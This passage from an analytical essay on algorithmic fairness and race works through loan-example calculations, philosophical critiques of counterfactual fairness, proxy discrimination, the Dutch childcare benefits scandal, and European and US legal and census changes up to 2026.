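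The second half of the dilemma combines several worries. One is reification, in which people take an assigned label for a natural trait. Another is what Benthall and Haynes call an "exposure threat", in which someone uses the racial labels a company has stored for racist ends. They also expect policies that name races to attract political opposition. A constraint could lead to stolen data or a political backlash without changing anyone's beliefs about race, so evidence of those harms is not evidence of reification.

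### Blind systems and racial projects

Benthall and Haynes propose three questions for classifying a system. The first is how its designers built the software, which may be blind to race, be a racial project itself, or enable its users' racial projects. The second is whether the input data carry racial labels, which may come from other people or from the person they describe. The third is whether the results carry racial labels, which the system may assign or users may infer, as when someone judges the race of the faces in search results.

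The table applies these questions to systems from earlier sections. Benthall and Haynes discuss COMPAS and the Facebook feature themselves.

| System | Software | Racial labels going in | Racial labels coming out |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Blind | None | None, though reporters later compared the scores by race |
| Facebook's affinity feature | A racial project that also enabled advertisers' projects | None, only users' activity | Assigned by the system |
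| Old kidney equation | A racial project | The label in the patient's record | None, only a number |
| Meta's Variance Reduction System | A racial project | None, only surnames and locations | Estimated by the system, for its own use |
| Lender bound by demographic parity | A racial project | The applicant's own answer, or an estimate | None, only a decision |

The scheme is useful for finding where race enters a system, but it does not indicate how much harm the system does. The health-care software that predicted costs was race-blind and the kidney equation used race, yet both kept Black patients from care. Meta's system and the kidney equation are both racial projects, but Meta's system was meant to undo a racial skew, while the kidney equation delayed transplants. Calling a constraint a racial project therefore cannot settle whether a lender should adopt it. Benthall and Haynes also accept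 that the classes overlap and call them heuristics.

### The loan example under two constraints

In the loan example, 50 percent of group 0 and 30 percent of group 1 qualify, and the lender can serve 40 percent of people overall. Each group's qualified share, q, then becomes 0.8q + 0.2s, where s is the share of the group that gets a loan. The lender who favoured the stronger group made 59 loans per 100 people in group 0 and 21 per 100 in group 1. If that lender serves qualified people first, everyone who qualifies in group 0 gets a loan but only about 70 percent of those who qualify in group 1 do, which violates equality of opportunity.

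The lender can satisfy equality of opportunity by lending to every qualified person and nobody else, which uses exactly the loans it has. This is the proportional division from the original example, so the constraint keeps the gap at 0.20, preventing it from either growing or shrinking.

Demographic parity sets s at 0.4 for both groups. Group 0 falls to 0.48 and group 1 rises to 0.32, so the gap narrows to 0.16, then to 0.128 after two years and about 0.02 after ten.

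That good result depends on the rule's assumption that a loan helps unqualified people as much as qualified ones. Suppose instead that only qualified borrowers gain, and that each loan to an unqualified person lowers the group's next q by c, because people who default damage their credit. Under demographic parity, each group receives 40 loans per 100 people. In group 0, all 40 go to qualified people. In group 1, 30 go to qualified people and 10 to unqualified ones. Group 1's next q is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.30 − 0.1c, or 0.30 − 0.1c.

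| Harm per unqualified loan (c) | Group 0 next year | Group 1 next year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Once c passes 0.2, the gap is wider than it was before the lender adopted the constraint. At that point, a loan to an unqualified person does more harm than a loan to a qualified person does good. Below 0.2, the gap narrows only because ten qualified people in every hundred in group 0 went without a loan, and group 1 has gained nothing. Liu and colleagues found similar harm with real credit scores in their work on delayed impact. Whether a constraint slows the cycle therefore depends on how loans affect the people who receive them, which a lender can measure.

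### Race as a column of data

Swapping the 0s and 1s in the formula for demographic parity doesn't change its meaning. Hanna and colleagues object to this kind of symmetry. They regard race as a hierarchical relation between groups that institutions maintain, whereas a data column treats it as a trait of individuals. They argue that group fairness then aims for sameness between groups without accounting for how the groups came to differ. The unchanged gap in the loan example illustrates their point, since equality of opportunity takes the 50 and 30 percent as given.

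This seems right as a criticism of treating a formula as a full account of racial justice, but it is a weaker reason to give up the labels, which Hanna and colleagues want to keep. They support reporting a system's performance separately for each group, as a description rather than a target. They also recommend examining institutions before sorting individuals. Their example is a study by Rashida Richardson and colleagues of 13 places with predictive policing. In nine of them, the software used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. An auditor could discover this without labeling individuals by race.

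Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, similarly objects that researchers let A stand for race, sex, age or disability as if the choice made no difference. One widely used test of language models took stereotypes about particular groups and applied each to every group, so it counted "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype, although the common stereotype is nearly the opposite.

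The difference on Wang's list that matters most for the cycle is that American neighbourhoods often separate people by race but not by sex. Men and women mostly share households, so some of the benefit of a woman's loan reaches men. A loan to a family in a segregated district is more likely to benefit people of the same race. The same constraint could therefore have different long-run effects on racial gaps and gaps between men and women, even if the first-year numbers were identical.

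Wang asks researchers to justify carrying a method over from one kind of group to another. This does not require a separate method for each form of discrimination. Pay gaps, for example, can be measured in the same way for many groups. A lender could justify a constraint by stating which link of the cycle it expects the constraint to weaken.

### Changing race and holding the rest fixed

Demographic parity and equality of opportunity compare groups. Another family of criteria asks about one person: would this applicant have got the loan if her race had been different? Matt Kusner and colleagues turned the question into a criterion called counterfactual fairness in 2017. For an applicant with data x and label 0, it requires:

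P(Ŷ(A←0) = 1 | X = x, A = 0) = P(Ŷ(A←1) = 1 | X = x, A = 0)

Ŷ(A←1) is the decision the model would have made if the applicant's label had been 1 and everything that race influences had changed with it. If race affects where people live, her postcode changes too. A narrower test, the direct effect, changes her race but leaves her postcode as it is. Lawyers use a similar idea. As Phenomenal World (2019) recounts, the computer scientist Judea Pearl supports his causal account of discrimination by citing a decision in which the court asked how the employer would have treated an employee of another race if everything else had been the same.

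Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this model of discrimination is wrong. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy wears white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the sketch, like real experiments with false names, changes only the signs of race, such as skin colour or a name. She argues that anyone who holds that race is a social construction cannot also hold that race consists of its signs. The more usual objection is that nobody can change a person's race in an experiment, but she thinks the sketch and the experiments get around that problem well enough. On her account, calling an act discriminatory already partly judges it wrong, and that judgement needs a view of what the category means and of what people owe each other.

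Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, give the argument a formal target. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. Pearl draws this as a diagram in which sex affects the choice of department, and both affect admission. In equations:

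department = f(sex)

admission = g(sex, department)

To find the direct effect of sex on admission to mathematics, the analyst sets everyone's department to mathematics, switches sex from male to female and compares the admission rates. This works only if the equations are modular, meaning that someone could change one without changing the other.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that social categories are modular. They ask the reader to imagine that all Catholics stopped going to Sunday Mass and went to synagogue on Saturdays. A modular diagram implies that "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects. But Mass is a constituent of Catholicism, as hydrogen is of water, and not an effect of it. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what sex means in society. They extend the argument to race, so a lender's analyst who holds the postcode fixed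 and changes only the applicant's race would remove part of what race is in a segregated city.

Taken strictly, the objection also applies to the cycle, in which racial labels cause people to live apart. If living in a segregated district is part of being Black in Chicago, the label cannot be a separate cause of living there. Benthall and Haynes can answer this because they treat the ascription of race as an event. An estate agent who judges a buyer's race on Monday and hides a listing from her on Tuesday has done two things at different times, so the first can cause the second. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves use order in time to distinguish causes from constituents.

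*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly concludes, from a review of philosophy and social science, that counterfactual fairness might require an incoherent theory of race. These objections do not affect the calculation of demographic parity, because a lender can compare the approval rates of two groups without imagining anyone in a different group.

### How race could still be a cause

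*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) avoids the problem by studying perceived race. The cause is the race a prosecutor or loan officer believes a person to be on first seeing their name or face. Whatever happened to the person before that moment cannot be an effect of the perception, so the analyst may hold it fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view in research on causal inference, and they warn that studies based on it could decide whether discrimination claims succeed in court.

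The approach suits a human decision-maker better than a model. A lending program with no race column and no estimate of race does not perceive anyone's race, so it would pass the test however heavily it relied on postcodes.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, divide race into parts, such as skin colour, name, dialect and neighbourhood, and study the parts that someone can change. Wasow and Sen (2025), in their lecture *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, call this a partial solution. They report that about 90 percent of Americans named Washington are Black and 98 percent of those named Yoder are white. An experimenter can put either name on the same application. The best part to study varies by country. In Haiti, where most people identify as Black, skin tone explains more of the economic variation than racial categories do, while in Guatemala the categories explain more.

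This reply is the most practical for auditing a model. Hofmann and colleagues did much the same when they changed only the dialect of a text and found that language models produced harsher judgments of the speaker. But testing one component of race can miss the effects of others, and it can also attribute too much to race. A lender who avoids a mostly Black district only because it floods every spring is reacting to a neighbourhood, and calling that a reaction to race takes further argument.

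In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) think these proposals leave the problem of modularity unsolved. They start with a bird that pecks at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, it does so both because the object is crimson and because it is red. The two explanations are compatible because red is a more general description of crimson. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade, yet colour still causes the pecking. Mossé and colleagues likewise treat race as a general description of a person's appearance, ancestry, name and social position. Race can be a cause at this more general level even though nobody can change it without changing some of those features.

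We can speak of the effect of changing a category, such as color or race, only if different ways of making the change have about the same effect. If a bird pecks at red objects but not blue ones, a change from any shade of red to any shade of blue stops it from pecking. In a well-known experiment, employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50 percent more often than applicants with Black-sounding names and otherwise similar résumés. Calling this the effect of race assumes that a change of name stands in for a change of race. If changing a loan applicant's name altered the chance of approval by 2 percentage points and changing the postcode altered it by 10, there would be no single effect of race to report.

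Mossé and colleagues concede that somebody still has to decide which features make up race, a partly moral decision on which the two sides disagree. People who think race consists of ancestry and appearance can hold a postcode fixed in good conscience, but those who think it includes social position cannot. *Causal agnosticism about race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring causation are often not met. A lender that adopts counterfactual fairness cannot withhold judgement, because it has to place the postcode somewhere in its causal diagram.

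### Race as a predictor

Some economists and computer scientists want models to use race more directly, as an input to the prediction. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a preference for fairness should affect only how an institution uses a prediction. In their view, a college should predict each applicant's performance as accurately as it can, with race included, and then set different cutoffs for different groups if it wants a more equal class. In their data on college admissions, including race could improve both equity and efficiency.

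Suppose a lender approves people who have at least an 85 percent chance of repaying. Among applicants with a certain income, 80 percent of group 0 and 90 percent of group 1 repay, perhaps because people in group 1 had to be more careful with money to reach that income. Group 0 makes up 70 percent of these applicants. A model that doesn't use race predicts the average, 83 percent, for all of them, so the lender refuses everyone. A model that uses race predicts 90 percent for group 1, so the lender approves those applicants and earns more.

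Including race in the model can also hurt the disadvantaged group. Suppose 92 percent of group 0 and 72 percent of group 1 repay, for an average of 86 percent. The model without race gives everyone a loan, while the model with race, at the same cutoff, denies loans to group 1. Greater accuracy helps the disadvantaged group only if the model without race underrates it or the lender sets a lower cutoff for it, which is the second half of Kleinberg and colleagues' advice.

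In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel warn that banning the use of protected attributes can hurt the people the ban is supposed to protect. They generally prefer to treat people alike when the best available estimates put them at similar risk.

Some evidence comes from *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender. It reports that risk estimates made without race and gender were off by different amounts for different groups. Adding both brought the estimates into line with actual defaults in every group, and would have removed the differences in price between equally creditworthy groups. The audit presents this model only as an illustration, since American lenders may not legally use it.

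*Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) measures how much race improves predictions of lung function. In UK Biobank, a large British health database, adding race to a model that included height cut the average error for Black people by 47.4 percent. Once the model also included sitting height, waist circumference and immigration status, adding race cut the error by 24.8 percent. In an American health survey, the reduction fell from 29.5 percent to 0.9 percent when the model included the two extra body measurements, then rose to 10.7 percent when it also included immigration status. Adding race made almost no difference to the error for white people.

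Much of what race added was therefore information about body shape and life history that the simpler models lacked. This supports using race when nothing better is available, but it also gives researchers a reason to measure these factors directly. However, a smaller error does not always help the patient, because a model that accurately predicts low volumes in damaged lungs makes the damage look normal.

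*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) draws on work by the economist Charles Manski and colleagues, who questioned the arguments for removing race from medical predictions. It argues that advocates of removal have never made clear why a socially constructed category should be unfit to predict illness. This is correct about prediction, since income is also socially constructed and predicts illness very well. But Benthall and Haynes object to what people come to believe when they use the category, and accurate predictions do not answer that objection.

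### Does a constraint strengthen racial categories?

The claim that fairness constraints reify race rests on argument. For it to be true, a constraint must lead someone to believe more firmly than before that racial groups differ by nature. Benthall and Haynes support the claim with history and sociological theory and do not measure anyone's beliefs. They also describe their own alternative's effect on racial politics as a hypothesis, and testing it would require a working system and perhaps a study that follows users over time. Hanna and colleagues cite many scholars who hold that careless use of racial categories in medicine and genetics leads people to mistake social causes for biological ones, but they report no experiment of their own.

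The argument is more convincing for some uses of race than for others. The old kidney equation multiplied a result by a fixed number if the patient was Black, and that number looks very much like a fact about Black bodies. Demographic parity contains no such number and implies nothing about why groups differ. Borrowers do not have to see the labels, and Meta's advertisers do not see the races that its system estimates. The people most exposed to the labels are the engineers and managers who look at a chart of two groups every week. They might come to think of the groups as natural, or they might take the chart as a reminder that their own product helps produce the gap.

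Published statistics reach far more people. In experiments published in 2014, the psychologists Rebecca Hetey and Jennifer Eberhardt presented the prison population as more Black to some people than to others. Those who saw the larger Black share worried more about crime and were more willing to accept harsh policies. These results give reason to doubt that publicizing a disparity will by itself create support for reducing it. However, the experiments measured support for punishment, not the belief that race is natural, and an audit of a lender may not affect people the way a picture of a prison does.

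A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could give loan officers the same audit broken down by race, by race with an explanation of the causes, or by district alone, and then ask them why they think repayment differs. If the officers who saw only racial figures blamed the borrowers' nature more often, that would support Benthall and Haynes's claim, and the version with an explanation would show whether a paragraph of context is enough to prevent this. At present, a lender that drops a constraint for fear of reification may be giving up a measurable benefit without being able to measure the harm it hopes to avoid.

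### Recording where each label came from

Benthall and Haynes's advice to note who assigned each racial label, when and in what circumstances is a modest remedy that works with any constraint. Without the note, they argue, a label looks like a permanent feature of the person. With it, the label is plainly a record of something that somebody did. One invented man might have these entries:

| Label | Who assigned it | When | Circumstances |
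|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic, race not given | He did | 2019 | Loan form with separate questions on race and ethnicity |
| White | A police officer | 2021 | By sight, at a traffic stop |
| 62 percent likely to be Hispanic | A program | 2024 | From his surname and census tract |

An analyst who sees only "white" cannot tell that the other two entries exist, or whether "white" is the right label for their question. Benthall and Haynes would add the political background, such as whether a one-drop rule was in force, because it affects how many people are in each category.

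The notes matter to a constraint because errors in the labels weaken it. Suppose that clerks mislabel a random 10 percent of each group in the loan example, and that the lender then gives loans to 40 percent of each recorded group, qualified people first. The lender's records show parity, but the loans actually go to about 43 percent of group 0 and 37 percent of group 1. Under the original rule, the gap then narrows to 0.17 in the first year instead of 0.16. If the notes showed that one office had guessed applicants' races while another had asked, the lender could find and correct the faulty labels.

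Courts can also demand this information. The U.S. Department of Justice accused a sheriff in Alamance County, North Carolina, of targeting Latinos. As Kohler-Hausmann recounts, the department's expert had two observers sit in parked cars, count the drivers who broke traffic laws and note which of them looked Hispanic. The judge excluded the study because the observers had followed no stated standard for deciding who was Hispanic. He remarked that other observational studies had compared African-American drivers with everyone else, as though deciding who was African-American needed less explanation. The government lost the case in 2015.

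Hanna and colleagues ask researchers to explain why they chose their racial categories and, where possible, to collect several measures of race for the same people. They cite Howell and Emerson, who compared five ways of measuring race and found that a five-category measure of how people identify themselves explained the most inequality in income, housing and health. A lender that collected more than one measure could check whether its fairness constraint holds under each.

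Neither step removes the dilemma, because a carefully dated label still places a person in a racial category. More detailed records also make the exposure threat worse, since a thief or a hostile official would get three labels instead of one. A lender can limit that risk by storing the labels apart from its loan files and giving access only to the people who train and audit the model. The lender can still impose a fairness constraint during training and then run the finished model without using anyone's race.

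## Leaving race out of decisions and records

A lender can keep race out of the data its model uses. A regulator can stop comparing the model's decisions by race, and a government can stop recording race, which prevents anyone from making the comparison. These choices have different effects, though people often defend or attack all of them as "colour-blindness". The health-care software that predicted costs did not use race. Because the hospital had recorded race separately, Obermeyer and colleagues could still show that the software underrated Black patients' needs.

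Benthall and Haynes warn that systems reproduce inequality even when their models do not use race as an input. How far this is true depends on how much the remaining data reveal about race.

### How proxies carry race into a blind model

Suppose a bank has two groups of applicants, equal in size and equally creditworthy. Its loan officers have approved 50 percent of group 0 and 30 percent of group 1. The bank trains a model to imitate those decisions but removes the racial labels. If nothing else in the data is related to race, the model can learn only the average, so it approves 40 percent of each group.

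Next, suppose the data include postcodes, and 80 percent of group 0 live in the north while 80 percent of group 1 live in the south. The officers approved 46 percent of northern applicants (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30) and 34 percent of southern ones. A model that approves people at their district's old rate will approve 43.6 percent of group 0 and 36.4 percent of group 1, a gap of 7.2 points. The gap grows if the data contain more variables that split the groups 80 to 20 and are otherwise unrelated to each other.

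| Proxies in the data | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points |
| 1 | 7.2 points |
| 2 | 10.6 points |
| 3 | 13.2 points |
| 5 | 16.2 points |
| Race itself | 20 points |

Real proxies overlap, since a person's postcode and school give much the same information, so the gap would usually grow more slowly than this. Even so, a model with hundreds of variables may discriminate almost as much as the officers did. With one or two weak proxies, leaving race out removes at least about half the discrimination. Benthall and Haynes are right about models trained on rich data, but a model that leaves race out can still discriminate less than the people it replaces.

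The bank could also remove the postcode. But many proxies for race help to predict repayment, and removing information can widen racial gaps. The economists Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after bans on asking about criminal records on application forms. Among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the bans and 43 percent more afterwards. Employers who could no longer see whether an applicant had a criminal record apparently guessed from the applicant's name. A model that isn't given names could not do this, but it might rely more heavily on the remaining proxies.

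### What counts as a proxy

A bank that wants to remove every proxy for race first has to decide which variables are proxies. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that neither statisticians nor courts have a settled definition. Correlation with race is not enough to define a proxy, because almost everything in a segregated society correlates with race to some degree. Few programmers would think to remove online purchases or location data, though these may reveal more about race than income or a postcode does. Courts have been inconsistent, accepting ancestry and geographic location as proxies for race but rejecting pending criminal charges and hairstyles strongly associated with one race.

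The article also questions whether race is separate from its proxies. When Bhagat Singh Thind's case reached the appeals court, the judges asked the Supreme Court whether "a high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood", born in Amritsar, was white. They were using caste, ancestry and birthplace to determine his race. If such features help to make someone a member of a race, a programmer cannot remove them and keep race intact.

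One technical answer is to "purge" the proxies. The bank trains its model with race included, so that the model can separate the effect of race from that of the postcode. The bank then gives every applicant the same value for race when it makes decisions. In the example, the officers treated north and south alike, so the model would attribute the whole gap to race. The purged version would approve 40 percent of each group. This works better than leaving race out from the start, but it requires racial labels. It also doesn't remove any effect of the postcode itself. If southerners repay less often because jobs in the south are worse, that will still count against them.

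Another answer is to ignore the inputs and compare the results by race. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* objects that someone must then decide how large a gap is acceptable, and that a programmer who attributes part of the gap to inborn difference writes a belief about race into the system. That is a real danger, as the lung equations showed. But a lender can accept that a gap existed before its decision without believing that the gap is inborn. The lender must still judge how much of the gap to correct, and the article is right that no formula determines this.

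### The case for colour-blind rules

The best-known statement of the colour-blind principle is "Our constitution is color-blind," which Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in 1896 when he cast the only Supreme Court vote against racially separate railway carriages. In the same opinion, he called white people the country's dominant race and expected them to remain so. He evidently thought that equal legal treatment was compatible with lasting inequality, and critics of the principle still argue that it is.

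The writer Coleman Hughes defends this approach in *The End of Race Politics* (2024). He argues that people should treat each other without regard to race in public policy and private life, though he does not claim that they can avoid noticing it. He would base help for the disadvantaged on income, so that it reaches poor people of every race and no official has to decide who is Black.

Justice Neil Gorsuch attacked the racial categories themselves in 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. He pointed out that federal officials had devised them in the 1970s, and that "Asian" covers about 60 percent of the world's population. Benthall and Haynes also think the categories are arbitrary and that the state helps to maintain them, but they disagree with Gorsuch about what happens when the state stops using them.

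A government's promises about how it will use racial data do not bind the next government, and history also gives some support to people who distrust racial records. During the Second World War, the Census Bureau gave the army neighbourhood counts of Japanese Americans, which helped the army round them up for internment. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer later found that the bureau had also handed over some individual names.

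In *The Anatomy of Racial Inequality* (2002), the economist Glenn Loury, who modelled self-confirming stereotypes with Stephen Coate, distinguishes race-blind methods from indifference to racial results. A government could choose a race-blind method, such as grants for poor districts, because it expects the grants to narrow the gap between Black and white residents. Someone who accepts Hughes's rule about methods can still want to know whether the gap narrows, and finding out requires comparing results by race.

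Help based on parental income would miss the earnings gap that Chetty and colleagues found between Black and white men whose parents had equal incomes. The colour-blind argument is strong against a lender that treats two otherwise identical applicants differently because of race. It is much weaker against an auditor who compares the lender's decisions by race afterwards, since the audit doesn't decide who gets a loan.

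### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands does not record its residents' race, but it does record their nationality, which the tax authority used when deciding whom to suspect of fraud.

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare benefit. From 2013, the tax authority used a risk model to choose which claims to check. The model learned from earlier claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and gave each new claim a score. One of its indicators was whether the parent had Dutch nationality. Low income also raised the score. The highest-scoring claims went to an official, who was not told why the model had picked them.

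Nationality also entered the work by hand. When officials suspected some people with Ghanaian nationality of fraud, they examined other claimants who shared it.

A check could cost parents a lot of money because officials applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis. A parent who had missed a signature or failed to pay a small part of the fees could lose the benefit for the whole year and owe tens of thousands of euros. Officials accused many parents of intent or gross negligence and refused them a payment plan. Some lost their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims.

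The Dutch childcare benefits scandal came to light without racial statistics. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, represented parents who had lost their benefits. They had all used the same childcare agency in Eindhoven, and many were from immigrant families. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority over these cases in 2017. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament kept asking for documents. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's model had used a nationality indicator, and ruled that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had stopped using the indicator in 2018.

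The investigators could find the nationality indicator because it was an explicit input to the model. If the model had used only postcodes and income, its list of inputs would have looked harmless. Nationality was also a rough proxy for ethnic origin, since many people of Surinamese, Turkish or Moroccan descent in the Netherlands are Dutch citizens. Removing the indicator would not have helped a citizen whom the model flagged because of a low income.

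Statistical evidence came only in 2022, about eight years after the Eindhoven parents lost their benefits. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used official data on where parents and their own parents were born, and found that parents of foreign origin had been more likely to face checks. The country kept no racial records, so measuring the harm required a close substitute. The lack of such records had not stopped officials from treating foreign origin as a sign of fraud.

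### European law

European law treats race mainly as sensitive information. The General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids organisations from processing data on racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as explicit consent. But a directive from 2000 also forbids indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage without good reason. The directive does not cover different treatment based on nationality as such, so a claimant who objects to a nationality indicator has to show that the indicator is connected with ethnic origin.

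A Bulgarian case shows how a court can find such discrimination without labelling individuals. Because of tampering, an electricity company fixed its meters about six metres up on poles in a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, but at eye level elsewhere. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination, since the practice burdened everyone who lived there. The court needed information about sorting, namely who mostly lived in the district.

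A model with hundreds of inputs is harder to examine this way, so the EU's AI Act of 2024 makes an exception to the general ban on processing sensitive data. Article 10(5) lets the provider of a high-risk system process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many that assess creditworthiness, job applications or claims for public benefits. The provider must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the sensitive data, may not pass them on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias.

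In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, and replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary". European data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep "strictly necessary". Under either wording, the law permits a test but does not supply the data for it, so a Dutch or French lender that has never asked about ethnic origin would have to start asking or estimate it from names and addresses.

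This arrangement seems the least likely of those here to strengthen racial categories, because the label exists only for the test and the provider then deletes it. After deletion, though, an auditor checking two years later whether the bias has returned must collect the labels again.

### American law in December 2026

In the United States, race-conscious decisions are now hard to defend legally. Government bodies may classify people by race only for a compelling purpose and by narrowly tailored means, and the 2023 admissions ruling made that standard very hard for universities to meet. Federal credit law forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race. A lender that enforced demographic parity by setting a lower cutoff for Black applicants would therefore risk a lawsuit. It is less clear whether a lender may use racial labels to train a model that does not use race when scoring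 applicants.

Disparate-impact law used to offset this restriction. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required diplomas and test scores for jobs that did not need them. Since that case, an employer can be liable for a neutral rule that excludes more Black applicants. The employer can defend the rule as necessary to the business, and the applicant can answer that another rule would work as well with less harm. In the bank example, the officers' prejudice reached the model through postcodes. An applicant could not show that the model treated her differently because of race, but she might show that its results were worse for her group.

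In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop giving priority to disparate-impact claims. *Race-Conscious Data* (Lin, 2026) quotes the order's reason, that the doctrine threatens civil rights law by "mandating, rather than proscribing, discrimination". The objection has some merit. An employer afraid of a lawsuit may hire by quota, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city of New Haven had broken the law when it threw out a firefighters' promotion test because of its racial results. But the doctrine allows any rule that the business needs, and an employer can often reduce a disparity by finding a better test.

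Agencies have since acted on the order or on the same policy.

| Agency | Change | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Repealed its disparate-impact rules for recipients of its funds (December 2025) | The test for disparities |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Removed or narrowed three protections in its fair lending rule (2026) | The test, and some race-conscious lending |
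| Housing department | Proposed to withdraw its disparate-impact rule (2026) | The test |
| Federal Trade Commission | Ended enforcement of disparate-impact claims (August 2026) | The test |
| Seven federal agencies | Withdrew guidance that encouraged special purpose credit programs (August 2026) | Race-conscious lending |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Sent a plan to end employers' reports on workforce race for White House review (May 2026) | Records |

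The repeal of the disparate-impact rules for federal funding has the most complete effect. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals cannot sue under those rules, so once the Justice Department dropped its own version, nobody could enforce it. The department gives grants to police forces, and if one of them used predictive software that sent most patrols to Black neighbourhoods, residents would now have to show that the force intended to discriminate.

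In lending, the CFPB's rule removes disparate-impact liability, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special purpose credit programs. These programs let lenders offer, for example, help with a deposit to a group that has had trouble getting credit. The bureau has also withdrawn its 2020 advice on setting them up (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*), and Volkova (2026) reports the wider withdrawal by seven agencies (*Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued over the rule on October 29, according to an announcement for the plaintiffs' lawyers (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

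An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court's 2015 decision still allows housing claims. Rejected applicants can therefore sue over hiring or tenant-screening software, but they must find and pay for their own experts. Federal Trade Commission investigators could demand a company's data, but the agency will no longer enforce disparate impact. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) describes this change as bringing the FTC into line with other agencies.

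Models can still use postcodes under the changes to disparate-impact rules. The changes remove a reason to reduce the disparity but leave the disparity itself in place, and anyone with the records can still see it. Ending special purpose credit programs, by contrast, removes a racial label from a lending decision. On Benthall and Haynes's view, this might weaken racial categories slightly, but some borrowers lose the help the programs gave them.

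### The proposal for the 2030 census

On September 10, 2026, the government proposed a rule that would bar questions about race and ethnicity from the 2030 census form, a break with every earlier census. The Census Bureau's notice, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), explains that the Constitution requires a count of people in order to divide seats in Congress among the states. It says this process should be "colorblind" and lists race among "immaterial personal characteristics". The notice also makes an independent proposal to exclude noncitizens without green cards from the count used to divide seats.

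The administration also gives practical reasons for dropping the questions, arguing that they put privacy at risk and that removing them would raise response rates (Schneider, 2026, *Millions wouldn't be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn't be gathered*). The bureau expects to rely more on records the government already holds (Contreras, 2026, *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*). It could still ask about race in the American Community Survey, an ongoing survey of a sample of households.

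The Population Association of America and Association of Population Centers (2026), which represent demographers, reply that the census form is already very short and that people who write in detailed answers about their origins are clearly willing to give them. The privacy argument is also hard to reconcile with a decision the administration had made only that summer. Schneider notes that it had banned the privacy protections of the 2020 census in favour of an older method or withholding data.

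The demographers' more serious objection is that analysts need the census to correct surveys. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people in a city reaches 80 Black residents, but the census shows that the city is 12 percent Black. The analyst can count each Black respondent as 1.5 people (120 ÷ 80) to correct the shortfall. Without the census figure, the analyst would not know that the survey had reached too few Black residents. The American Community Survey needs the same correction, so it cannot fully replace the census question on race.

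Other tools for studying the cycle, including the dissimilarity index and BISG estimates of race, use the same counts. Both could use survey estimates or 2020 data instead, but their error would grow each year. Researchers would then take longer to notice if segregation rose or fell in the 2030s.

The proposal may only change who classifies people by race, leaving the state involved. Contreras reports that the bureau already combines government and other records to determine people's race, and has not explained whether that system would replace their own answers in 2030. The demographers point out that such records often lack race or contain a label that someone else assigned. Court records, for instance, rarely list Hispanic people as Hispanic. Filling in the census from official files would shift some of the choice of category from the people counted to clerks and police officers, which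 in the cycle's terms would increase ascription.

Changing the census form can change the statistics. The number of people counted as having two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, and the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to better questions and coding. This is good evidence that the state shapes official categories, but it does not follow that estate agents would stop noticing race if it were removed from the form.

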